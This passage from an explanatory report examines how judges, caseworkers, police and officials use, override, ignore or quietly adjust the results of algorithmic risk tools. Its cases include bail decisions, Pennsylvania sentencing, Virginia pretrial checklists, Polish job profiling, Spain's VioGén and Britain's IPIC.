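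Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants of similar risk. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

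The weaker and better judges also reacted differently after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, and the crime had nothing to do with the next defendants. Among all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not noticeably fall.

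In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and less to race. The sample is small, and the "better" group is loosely defined, since it includes every judge the researchers considered less than 90% likely to do worse than the tool. As a group, though, these judges beat the tool by 1.5 points, while the rest did 3.5 points worse than it.

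A court that wanted to let only its skilled judges override the tool would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other characteristic the researchers tested, including experience, political party and override rate, clearly predicted skill. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would probably have reduced misconduct in this city on average, but it would also have prevented the corrections that the best judges were making.

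### Trials that hid the score from judges in half of cases

All 62 judges saw the tool's advice, so their records can't show how such advice affects decisions, but randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment can. Dozens of American jurisdictions use this assessment, which scores defendants by applying fixed weights to nine facts about their age and criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

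*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A second trial, in four Utah counties, supplied the data for *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Utah judges decided cases online from the charges and a police statement, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

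The table shows the results for 1,891 cases in Dane County and 9,855 in Utah. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge released the defendant without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge required cash, among cases where the tool recommended release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
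| Judge required no cash, among cases where the tool recommended something stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the score brought judges' decisions about 6 points closer to the tool's recommendations. In Dane County, this changed which defendants had to pay but not how many, much as access to a score in Colorado changed which families teams investigated. In Utah, where judges were far harsher than the tool, it led to more releases, but judges who saw a recommendation to release without cash bail still rejected it 72% of the time.

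Randomization also makes it possible to check whether the Dane County decisions became more accurate. Count it as an error if the judge releases someone without cash bail who then misses court, or requires cash from someone who would have come back anyway. Let F be the share of all defendants who make the first kind of error happen, C the share who must pay cash, and P the share who would miss court if the judge asked nobody for cash. Then

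errors = F + (C − (P − F)) = 2F + C − P.

Nobody knows P, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. F was 23.1% without the score and 23.3% with it, and C was 25.2% without it and 25.6% with it. Errors were therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher when judges saw the score, a difference that could easily be chance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a fuller version of this method and found no significant improvement in accuracy.

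Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the tool in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble. They tested the tool's actual recommendations, which would have required cash from more than a third of defendants, while the judge required it from a quarter. This is compatible with the finding that the tool beat 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and so tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash too often if its designers set the threshold too low.

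The Dane County result also depends on one judge because, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, the same judge handled every case in the trial. That judge may have been unusually good. Seeing the score in alternate cases might also have led the judge to apply its logic to the rest, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

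Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. They give considerable weight to the Dane County trial, describing its sample as reasonably large, although it covered many cases but not many judges. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias. Their conclusion fits most of the evidence on judges who may disregard the advice. Utah's 5-point rise in releases was also a modest effect.

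### Judges who follow release recommendations more often

Most places that adopt these tools cannot require judges to follow them, so researchers have compared judges who choose to follow them with judges who don't. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where the tool recommended release. About 15% of judges followed that advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from it, it was often because they gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

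Judges who followed the tool's advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, but the defendants assigned to them reoffended no more often. This comparison includes defendants who stayed in jail, so the extra releases should have raised the reoffending rate if the stricter judges had been detaining people likely to reoffend. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

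Anwar and colleagues infer that stricter judges could release more people without endangering the public. This is plausible and agrees with the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city that many detentions do little to prevent misconduct. But the judges who followed the tool did so by choice, and the researchers could not explain half of the variation in how often judges followed its advice. Those who followed it may also have been better at, say, choosing release conditions, so reluctant judges required to follow it would not necessarily get the same results.

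### Using the score to defend a decision

Interviews suggest that some judges consider how a decision will look when choosing whether to rely on a risk score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges said they relied on the scores when they were short of time or expected criticism, and set them aside when the scores did not suit the case.

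One judge admitted citing a low score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted locked up. Another interrupted a defence lawyer's argument about a defendant's low score and ordered detention because the man had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Many hearings opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score conflicted with the decision they wanted to make, judges said "despite the risk score" and moved on.

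The judges also described the lopsided fear of blame that Albright proposed to explain what happened in Kentucky. Esthappan concludes that scores mostly help judges justify harsh decisions, although the judge who cited a low score against a victim's wishes used it to justify leniency.

Fear of blame could also explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues attribute the change to the way vivid events distort people's sense of risk, but a judge worried about news coverage would have behaved the same way. Fear of blame cannot be the full explanation, because the same judges released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining. The interviews record what judges say they do, not how often a score changed an outcome. But they do give a reason to distrust agreement rates, since a judge can decide to release someone and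 cite the score afterwards.

### Other aims, biased arrest records and a single city

A bail judge might care about more than preventing misconduct. A judge who releases a slightly riskier parent so that the children have someone at home will look unskilled in this research. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers repeated the analysis giving serious crimes more weight, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. When they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. So the judges were probably worse at the task the law had set them. The result does not carry over to sentencing, where the law also lets judges weigh punishment and deterrence.

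Imai and colleagues raise a deeper version of this objection. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Two people may each have a 30% chance of rearrest, yet bail might prevent the crime in one case and make no difference in the other. The researchers' analysis of the Utah trial shows that the case for giving judges the score gets stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail itself. Someone who thinks bail does defendants little harm could reasonably prefer the decisions that judges made without the score.

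The data on misconduct may be biased too. Researchers usually learn of a new crime from an arrest, and police do not patrol all neighbourhoods equally. If the tool was trained on such arrests and researchers also use them to measure its accuracy, a judge who rightly discounts them will seem to be making mistakes. Missed court dates depend much less on policing, and Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only missed court dates. Bias in arrests therefore weakens the findings on rearrest more than the overall result. If arrests are biased, judges could also be fairer than the tool, and about a third of them did have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

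The 90% figure comes from one city, where judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might make better use of what they learn, or might pick up more misleading impressions. The share will surely differ elsewhere, but there too, judges with the same override rate can differ greatly in how good their overrides are. All 62 judges could reject the tool's advice without much effort, so their records can't show which overrides they would have dropped if each had required a written explanation.

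## Judges and child welfare workers who use a required tool in name only

A bail judge who rejects a tool's recommendation leaves a record of the disagreement, but there is no such record when officials never look at the result, fill in the form after they have decided, or change an answer until the result suits them. Pennsylvania's criminal courts are an extreme case. Since July 2020 the rules have required judges to use a risk instrument at sentencing, but only two of the 15 judges Pruss (2023) interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* said they regularly consulted it.

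### What Pennsylvania required

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to create a risk assessment instrument, hoping to keep less dangerous offenders out of prison. Under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, the commission "shall adopt" an instrument, but judges are not required to use it. A judge "may use" it to decide whether to order a presentence report, which describes the offence and the defendant's background.

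The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing took nine years and five proposals to approve a risk assessment tool for judges. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) would have required judges to consider a summary of the defendant's risk in certain felony cases. More than 100 people and organisations testified between 2017 and 2019, most of them against the tool. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, list racial bias, gender discrimination and due process among the witnesses' concerns. Probation officers objected to the extra work. The fifth proposal, the *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* of 2019, dropped the summary and all the risk labels, and the commission approved it by seven votes to two, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

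The instrument is a fixed points checklist that estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years. It uses age, gender, criminal record and the current offence to produce a score from 0 to 18. Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* class defendants with fewer than 5 points as low risk (about 18% of offenders), those with 12 or more as high risk (about 4%), and everyone else as "typical".

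Judges see neither the defendant's risk score nor the risk group. If the tool classifies the defendant as low or high risk, the sentencing form carries the words "Additional Information Recommended". Based on the commission's figures, about 18 of every 22 defendants with this notation are classified as low risk. But a judge who knows that the notation comes from a risk tool could easily take it as a warning, and one judge told Pruss that it might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was.

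The duty to use the tool requires little of judges. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* provide that the court "shall use" the instrument to identify cases that need more information. But the software automatically marks those cases on a form that judges receive anyway, and its recommendation to get more information is only advisory. Judges must consider any extra information that someone supplies, but a judge who never orders a report has none to consider.

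### Why judges ignored it

Pruss spoke to judges in five counties, including those containing Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and to probation officers and commission staff. Even the two judges who regularly consulted the tool could not recall a case where it had affected their decision to order a report.

The most common explanation was that the tool didn't help. It is meant to change how often judges order reports, which none of the judges wanted to change. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny Counties, the reports contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, they already include a more detailed risk assessment, which one self-described "cheerleader" for such tools preferred because it was "shinier and faster".

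The commission's concessions to its critics had also removed most of the information a judge might have found useful. More than half of the judges wanted something different, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. Some activists consider the weakening of the tool a victory, which is reasonable given their view of its dangers.

Many judges didn't know about the tool. The commission had planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One couldn't believe that the county used such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another was attending an online training session while answering Pruss's questions.

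Distrust of the tool usually came up later in the interviews. About half of the judges worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and some suspected racial bias. One judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of them thought this applied to themselves.

Pruss blames the way the courts and the commission were organised more than the judges' attitudes to algorithms, because most of the judges reported complying with the state's sentencing guidelines, which restrict them far more, and a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Both findings weigh against reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom, even though the judges' behaviour sounds like it. Pruss's explanation seems right, although judges who resented the tool may have found it more respectable to tell an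 interviewer that it wasn't useful.

The commission's first analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports. That result alone doesn't rule out a change in which defendants got one, like the change in which families Colorado's teams investigated, but the interviews make this unlikely in Pennsylvania. The commission has since published a revalidation of the instrument, according to its *Reports and Publications* page, but judges still had the same duties in January 2025.

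### Child protection forms completed after the decision

Child protection agencies have required their staff to complete risk assessment forms for decades. The worker answers set questions about the family, and fixed scoring rules, with no machine learning, convert the answers into a risk level. Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) studied such tools in Queensland, Australia, and found workers completing them after deciding what to do, so the forms only documented decisions they were supposed to inform.

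A form completed after the decision can still be useful, because an unexpected result can prompt second thoughts, as two high scores did in Douglas County. But a worker who has already decided knows which answers would support the decision, and has little reason to think hard about a doubtful answer.

Emily Bosk's 2018 research examines how workers and supervisors handle scores they dispute. A supervisor faced with a disputed score can approve an override, insist on the score, or send the form back for the worker to recheck the answers. Only the first adds to the override rate. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites Bosk's later work with Megan Feely as evidence that workers may have no guidance from their agency on such disagreements. Without guidance, a worker may see little difference between correcting a form and getting around it.

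Agencies may value a tool for reasons other than its influence on decisions. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, found that staff in two American counties, especially supervisors, saw their screening algorithm as a source of accountability as well as information. A completed form can provide accountability even if nobody used it to make the decision.

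### Pretrial officers who try different answers

Riley's fieldwork provides more direct evidence of adjusted answers. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and fill out a points checklist. The resulting risk level and the type of charge determine whether the tool recommends release.

One officer described going back to the answers on employment and drug abuse when a defendant was close to the line between the two recommendations. The officer would "play with it" to see whether a different answer changed the result. Usually it didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the better result, if it seemed legitimate.

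Officers can interpret the tool's questions differently. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, with or without tax records. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. To establish a history of drug abuse, one officer looked for convictions, treatment or failed tests, while another relied on conversation. The same defendant could therefore get different scores from two officers who were both trying to follow the manual.

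Virginia allows open overrides with a written justification, but state guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can stay within that limit by describing "mitigating/aggravating circumstances" to the court without a formal override. An officer with 100 recommendations can override 15 and add a paragraph discouraging the court from following any of the other 85. Officers therefore have less need to ration their overrides, and the official override rate will understate how often they disagree with the recommendations.

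Staff outside the agency can keep it from producing a score. Pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. The judge then received no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts counted a note about lack of cooperation against the defendant.

### Recording a session because the deadline is near

The tools in Pennsylvania, Queensland and Virginia assess members of the public. Maschke (2026), in *Discretion in Fidelity Practice*, studied an AI tool that assesses the workers. The tool records their sessions with clients and reports how faithfully they followed motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

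A 2018 federal law made some child welfare funding depend on this kind of monitoring, but it did not require AI. Maschke studied a child welfare nonprofit in a small rural state that adopted the tool partly because its managers were unsure what data the government would demand. The preliminary results draw on interviews with 25 frontline workers and 15 managers there and more than 120 hours of observation.

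Some workers saw the tool as a chance to improve their skills, but most experienced it as one more formality, and as psychologically unsafe for themselves and their clients. They still used it, but chose which sessions to record. Some recorded talkative clients, who they thought would give the software plenty to evaluate. Others picked sessions with "light" content to keep clients' private troubles off the recording. Others recorded whoever happened to be there when a deadline was near.

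Workers' choices about which sessions to record can make the reports misleading even if the software scores every recording correctly. Suppose a worker follows the method well in 12 of 20 sessions and records four of those 12, all with talkative clients. The reports will show perfect fidelity, although the true rate is 60%. A worker who records only because the deadline is near might give a fairer sample, since that choice has nothing to do with the client.

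### What each response leaves in the records

These responses fall into four kinds. Each can produce a file with no override in it, but they leave different traces.

| Response | Example | What the records contain | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | A Pennsylvania judge never notices the notation | An entry that the court received no additional information | Compare how often judges order reports just above and just below the cut-off scores |
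| Use after the decision | A Queensland worker completes the form late | A complete form that agrees with the decision | Compare the time of the form with the first action taken on the case |
| Adjusted answers | A Virginia officer changes the employment answer | The final answers, and earlier ones only if the software keeps them | Examine edits, look for scores bunched beside a cut-off, and rescore cases from independent evidence |
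| Token use | A counsellor records any session before the deadline | The required number of recordings | Plot recordings against deadlines and compare them with randomly chosen sessions |

Pennsylvania's form records whether the judge received and considered extra information, but it cannot distinguish a judge who read the recommendation and rejected it from one who never saw it. As in Kentucky, researchers could measure the recommendation's influence by comparing defendants on either side of a cut-off, since the notation appears at 4 points but not at 5. If judges order reports for 40% of defendants at 4 points and 30% at 5, the notation is probably having an effect, whereas if the rate is the same at both scores, it is not. This would be a better test than comparing the years before and after July 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting the courts.

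It is harder to prove that workers filled in the form after making up their minds, because they can decide on the drive back from a visit and still complete it before acting. An agency could ask a random half of its staff for a provisional decision before they open the form. If the final decisions in that half nearly always match the provisional ones, whatever the form's result, the form probably has little effect on decisions.

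Bunching can give a rough count of adjusted answers. Suppose an office would normally have about 100 defendants at the highest score that earns a release recommendation and 100 at the next score up. If its records show 115 and 85, officers may have moved about 15 people from the higher score to the lower one. But if some officers lower scores while others raise them, the changes cancel out and the distribution looks normal. The count also doesn't show whether the original or the adjusted answer was true.

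Riley uses "override" for all of these interventions, formal or not, and distinguishes whether an intervention is recorded from whether anyone sees the record. For example, a database may store every change to an answer, while the judge and the defence lawyer see only the final recommendation.

### Correcting a bad tool or hiding arbitrary treatment

Ignoring Pennsylvania's instrument may have spared some defendants harm, because a presentence report can take 60 days or longer and many low-risk defendants face only minor sentences. One judge gave a reason that others could examine, refusing to let anyone "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". A judge who didn't know about the notation wasn't correcting the instrument, and may have missed good candidates for an alternative to prison whom a fuller report would have identified.

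The Virginia officer who counted cash jobs as employment also reasoned sensibly that the question was really about whether a defendant's time had some structure. If every officer read it that way, the tool might well improve. As things stand, whether a house painter paid in cash gets credit for working depends on which officer comes to the jail. The judge cannot know this, and the defence lawyer has no stated reason to challenge.

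Open overrides are easier to contest, but the written reason may not be the real one. One officer told Riley that they never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", even though such defendants often had no criminal record. Another preferred to recommend against release in rape cases and let the judge decide otherwise, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency. An officer who writes "risk to public safety" in such a case records the override but hides the motive for it.

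Private corrections also prevent the agency from learning that its tool is wrong. Suppose cash workers reliably return to court but the manual counts them as unemployed. If officers record them as employed anyway, the next validation study will find that the employment question predicts well. The state will have no reason to rewrite the question, and cash workers whose officers follow the manual will keep losing points. The Veterans Administration doctors Lipsky describes created a similar problem, since their waiting list concealed how many patients needed outpatient care.

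### How common the workarounds are

Interviews can show that a practice exists and what people think they are doing, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them (17%). Even if those 15 had been a random sample, the share of Pennsylvania judges who regularly consult the instrument could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The sample probably overstates use, because judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree to talk, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool.

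The bias may be in the opposite direction for adjusted answers, because staff have good reason not to tell a researcher that they change a form to get a result. One officer's frank account could therefore describe a rare habit or a routine one. Maschke's findings come from a single organisation, where workers may have talked freely about choosing which sessions to record because there seems to have been no rule about it.

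Researchers can use the interviews to decide where to look. Virginia's pretrial agencies all use the same case management system, and Riley's officer named the two answers that were easiest to change. A researcher with access to those records could check whether "employed" and "no history of drug abuse" are unusually common among defendants who would otherwise just miss a release recommendation, and whether the pattern appears in the cases of a few officers or most of them.

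## Polish, Spanish and British systems whose results officials rarely change

Some officials are allowed to change a tool's result but rarely do. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centre clerks reportedly changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories a computer assigned to unemployed people. Spanish police reportedly keep about 95% of the ratings software gives to victims of domestic violence. In Britain, immigration officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a Home Office tool's recommendation, but not why they accept it.

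The Polish and British tools apply fixed rules. Spain's has used a weighted formula that the psychologist in charge of it called a "simple algorithm".

### Three profiles for unemployed people in Poland

In Poland, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer. Each piece of information, including demographic details such as age, earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total determined the person's profile, and the profile determined which kinds of help they could apply for.

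The form left little room for unusual circumstances. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. If a client was caring for a sick parent, had no car and had not worked for six years, the clerk had to decide which of these was the main obstacle.

Profile I was for people who seemed able to find work with little help, and covered 2% of the unemployed. Profile II was for people who needed support such as training, and covered 65%. Profile III was for those furthest from employment, and covered the remaining 33%. It gave access to a much narrower range of help, so a clerk who wanted to send someone in profile III on an ordinary training course had a practical reason to change the profile.

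Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) describes a law that required the local labour office to assign a profile to each unemployed person immediately after registration. The law left the method to a regulation written by the labour minister.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the Polish system, argues that this arrangement moved the rules on who gets help out of the law. Statutes had previously named the groups who qualified, but now a formula written by unknown experts assessed each individual. Bovens and Zouridis described the same shift in Dutch student grants.

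### Why Polish clerks changed so few profiles

The clerks changed fewer than 1% of the formula's results, so they corrected errors in fewer than 1% of cases even if every change was right. If the formula put 50 of every 1,000 people in the wrong profile and clerks changed fewer than 10, more than 40 errors remained. The clerks' review could have been adequate only if the formula was almost always right, or if they dealt with its errors in some other way.

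Job centre clerks complained that the closed list of help for each profile stopped them from helping people effectively, so their acceptance of the profiles is poor evidence that they approved of the system. But the complaints do not prove that the formula sorted people badly, because a clerk could agree that someone was far from employment and still object to the short list of help that followed.

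A more direct explanation for the low rate of changes is that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, as HIIG reports. HIIG also reports that people often experienced their profile as a barrier to particular kinds of help. If the rules did deter changes, the low rate reflects the procedure at least as much as the clerks' trust in the computer.

Secrecy must also have made it harder to dispute a profile. The government treated the scoring as confidential and published the rules only after a court judgment. The interview questions became public after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, intervened. Unemployed people who didn't know how many points each answer carried could hardly show a clerk which answer had produced the wrong profile.

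Panoptykon drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people. It recommended a right to appeal against the profile. Without that right, unemployed people who disagreed with their profile depended on the clerk to change it, and other people were less likely to notice the clerk's mistakes.

Clerks may also have used their discretion earlier, during the interview. They could choose how to explain a question or which preset answer best matched a vague reply, as Virginia's pretrial officers did when a defendant was close to a cut-off. HIIG concludes that how automated the system became depended above all on how people used it. But because the scoring was secret, clerks would have found it harder to adjust results deliberately, at least until they learned from experience which answers led to which profile.

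In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that parliament could not leave the profiling rules to a minister's regulation, so job centres stopped profiling the following year. The Tribunal did not have to decide whether the clerks' review had been meaningful, so another government could write the same formula into a statute and leave its clerks in the same position.

### How Spanish police rate the danger to a victim

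When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, police must ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into the VioGén system. The software then rates her risk of further abuse on a scale from no risk to extreme risk, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

The officer chooses from a package of protection measures tied to the risk rating, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. At the lowest levels, police discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they give her an alarm button, among other measures. Judges can also use the rating when they consider a restraining order, so an officer who accepts a rating that is too low may also weaken the woman's case in court.

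AlgorithmWatch reports that officers can manually raise the rating if they think the danger is greater. This is a sensible precaution because it lets officers add protection the formula would not have provided. But it does not correct ratings that are too high, which can take police time away from women in greater danger.

### What 95% acceptance can mean

AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same number. So does The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which attributes it to Spanish officials. These could be three separate measurements, but they may all come from the 2014 study. If so, the figure was already ten years old when officials repeated it.

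The 95% acceptance rate does not show that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, as Eticas infers, because excellent oversight could produce the same rate. Suppose the software rates 1,000 women and gets 50 ratings too low and 50 too high. If officers can only raise ratings and they correct every one that is too low, they will change 50 and accept the other 95%, including the 50 that are too high.

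The Interior Ministry would have to publish which ratings Spanish officers raised, and what later happened to those women, to show how close the officers come to this. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because a woman whose rating an officer raises gets more protection. If that protection works, she comes to no harm and the officer appears to have been too cautious.

### Harm among women with low ratings

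A low VioGén rating does not guarantee a woman's safety. The Star reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk later reported being harmed again, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. Since 2007, at least 247 women who had been assessed were later killed by a current or former partner. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

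These figures cannot show how accurate the formula is. The 55 deaths among women rated at negligible or low risk have to be compared with the number of women given those ratings. If 80% of all women assessed had them, the other 20% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths and would have been about three times as likely to be killed. If only 40% had them, those women would have been more likely to be killed than the rest, and the ratings would look badly misleading. Both calculations are also harder to interpret because police do more to protect women with high ratings.

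The figures also show how hard it is for an officer to improve on the rating. Of 100 women rated at negligible risk, about eight will report further harm. If an officer raises five of those ratings without useful extra information, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the five will belong to those eight women. To do better, the officer needs to know something the form leaves out, such as a threat the woman mentioned after the last question, and to have enough time with her to hear it.

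Women could help officers correct a rating that seems too low if they knew what it was, but Eticas reports that only 35% do. It also reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with VioGén. The Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, helped with the audit, so the interviews may have reached more women with bad experiences than a random sample would.

The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness. The acceptance and harm figures all predate the overhaul and may not describe how police use the new version. A lower acceptance rate since then would not necessarily mean officers had become more careful, because a worse formula would also give them more errors to correct.

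### The British tool that suggests which case to handle next

The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It described the tool during a freedom of information dispute, and the ICO, Britain's information and data protection regulator, reproduced the reply in its *Decision notice* (2024).

IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people according to set conditions. It produces a list of people in order of priority, with the immigration action that staff should consider next for each. Managers can narrow the list to suit current priorities. An official then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained", meaning it has not learned its rules from past cases.

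Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year trying to obtain documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one, and that a rejection stays open to change for longer than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without examining them.

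Officials may find it safer to reject a recommendation because they have longer to undo a rejection than an acceptance. But managers would also have longer to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and a hasty acceptance would become final sooner.

The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. This does not fully answer the concern, because an official with a target for finished cases would still save time by accepting recommendations quickly.

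The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for European citizens living in Britain. The Home Office says the tool never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next. The regulator read the unredacted documents and accepted this explanation. Both sides could be partly right, since the tool could suggest reviewing someone's bail conditions without proposing what they should be.

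Even a tool that only sets priorities can do harm. Privacy International points out that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, and such an error could put someone on the list for enforcement. Officials can correct that mistake by rejecting the recommendation. But if the rules leave out a person whose case needs urgent attention, officials have no recommendation to reject.

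### The cost of giving a reason

Having to give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation makes rejection more work, but how much this matters depends on how long the rest of the task takes. Suppose an official needs ten minutes to read a file and five more to explain a rejection. Accepting the recommendation without reading the file takes almost no time, reading the file and accepting takes ten minutes, and reading it and rejecting takes fifteen.

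If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an official who reads every file spends an average of 10.5 minutes on each, of which only half a minute goes to explaining rejections. Dropping the requirement to explain them would therefore do little to encourage an overworked official to start reading the files. It would matter more to an official who has read the file, has doubts and must decide whether to spend five more minutes explaining a rejection. The requirement probably discourages the rejections that officials feel least sure about.

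Accepting a recommendation also takes work. The Home Office says an accepted action doesn't happen until staff enter it in the main casework system. Officials may not mind this, because progressing cases is their job, but explaining a rejection may feel like wasted time.

The Home Office could ask officials for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Accepting one unread would then take five minutes instead of none if officials wrote something specific, but they might paste the same sentence into every file. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, yet they often did so because a few words were enough. A required reason seems to be a serious obstacle only if writing it takes real effort or a supervisor may hold it against the writer.

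The Home Office can use officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations to identify which rules produce bad ones. It checks its data and rules once a year using random samples. But if officials accept recommendations without explaining why, no one can tell from the records whether they studied the file or clicked through the list.

Neither Privacy International nor the Home Office's reply gives an acceptance rate for the tool, so the rule on reasons is evidence about the pressure on officials but doesn't show whether they give in to it.

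### The complaint to the regulator and continued use

Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International followed up its objections in August 2025 by filing a 94-page complaint asking the regulator to act against IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic monitoring of migrants. The group argues that the way the Home Office collects and processes migrants' data breaches privacy law. It had already won a complaint about the Home Office's use of GPS tags to track asylum seekers.

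The tool was still in use more than a year later. *New report* (2026), published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, another British campaign group, lists it among the systems that the Home Office currently uses to "prioritise and assess cases". The group's full study, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), draws on expert interviews and Home Office documents, and calls the tool "opaque". Pete Wishart, a member of parliament who wrote a foreword, says that asylum seekers need to know when the Home Office has used AI in their case to be able to challenge a mistake. The same problem arises with IPIC's fixed rules, because a migrant who doesn't know that the tool put their case on the list cannot tell the official that the underlying record is wrong.

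### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Several explanations could produce the same low rate of changes, and each system provides evidence on only some of them.

| Explanation | Poland | Spain | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | Staff complaints count weakly against this | Harm figures cannot settle it | No published accuracy figures |
| Disagreeing takes more work | The rules made changes difficult | A higher rating calls for more protection from police | Officials must explain a rejection |
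| Staff are short of time | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured | Campaigners cite targets and backlogs |
| Staff fear blame | Unmeasured | Could lead to more changes or fewer | Unmeasured |
| Staff lack training | Unmeasured | Officers are trained to overrule the tool | User guides exist, but their effect is unknown |
| Staff adjust the answers first | Possible during the interview | Possible when police enter the answers | Less likely, as the tool uses existing records |

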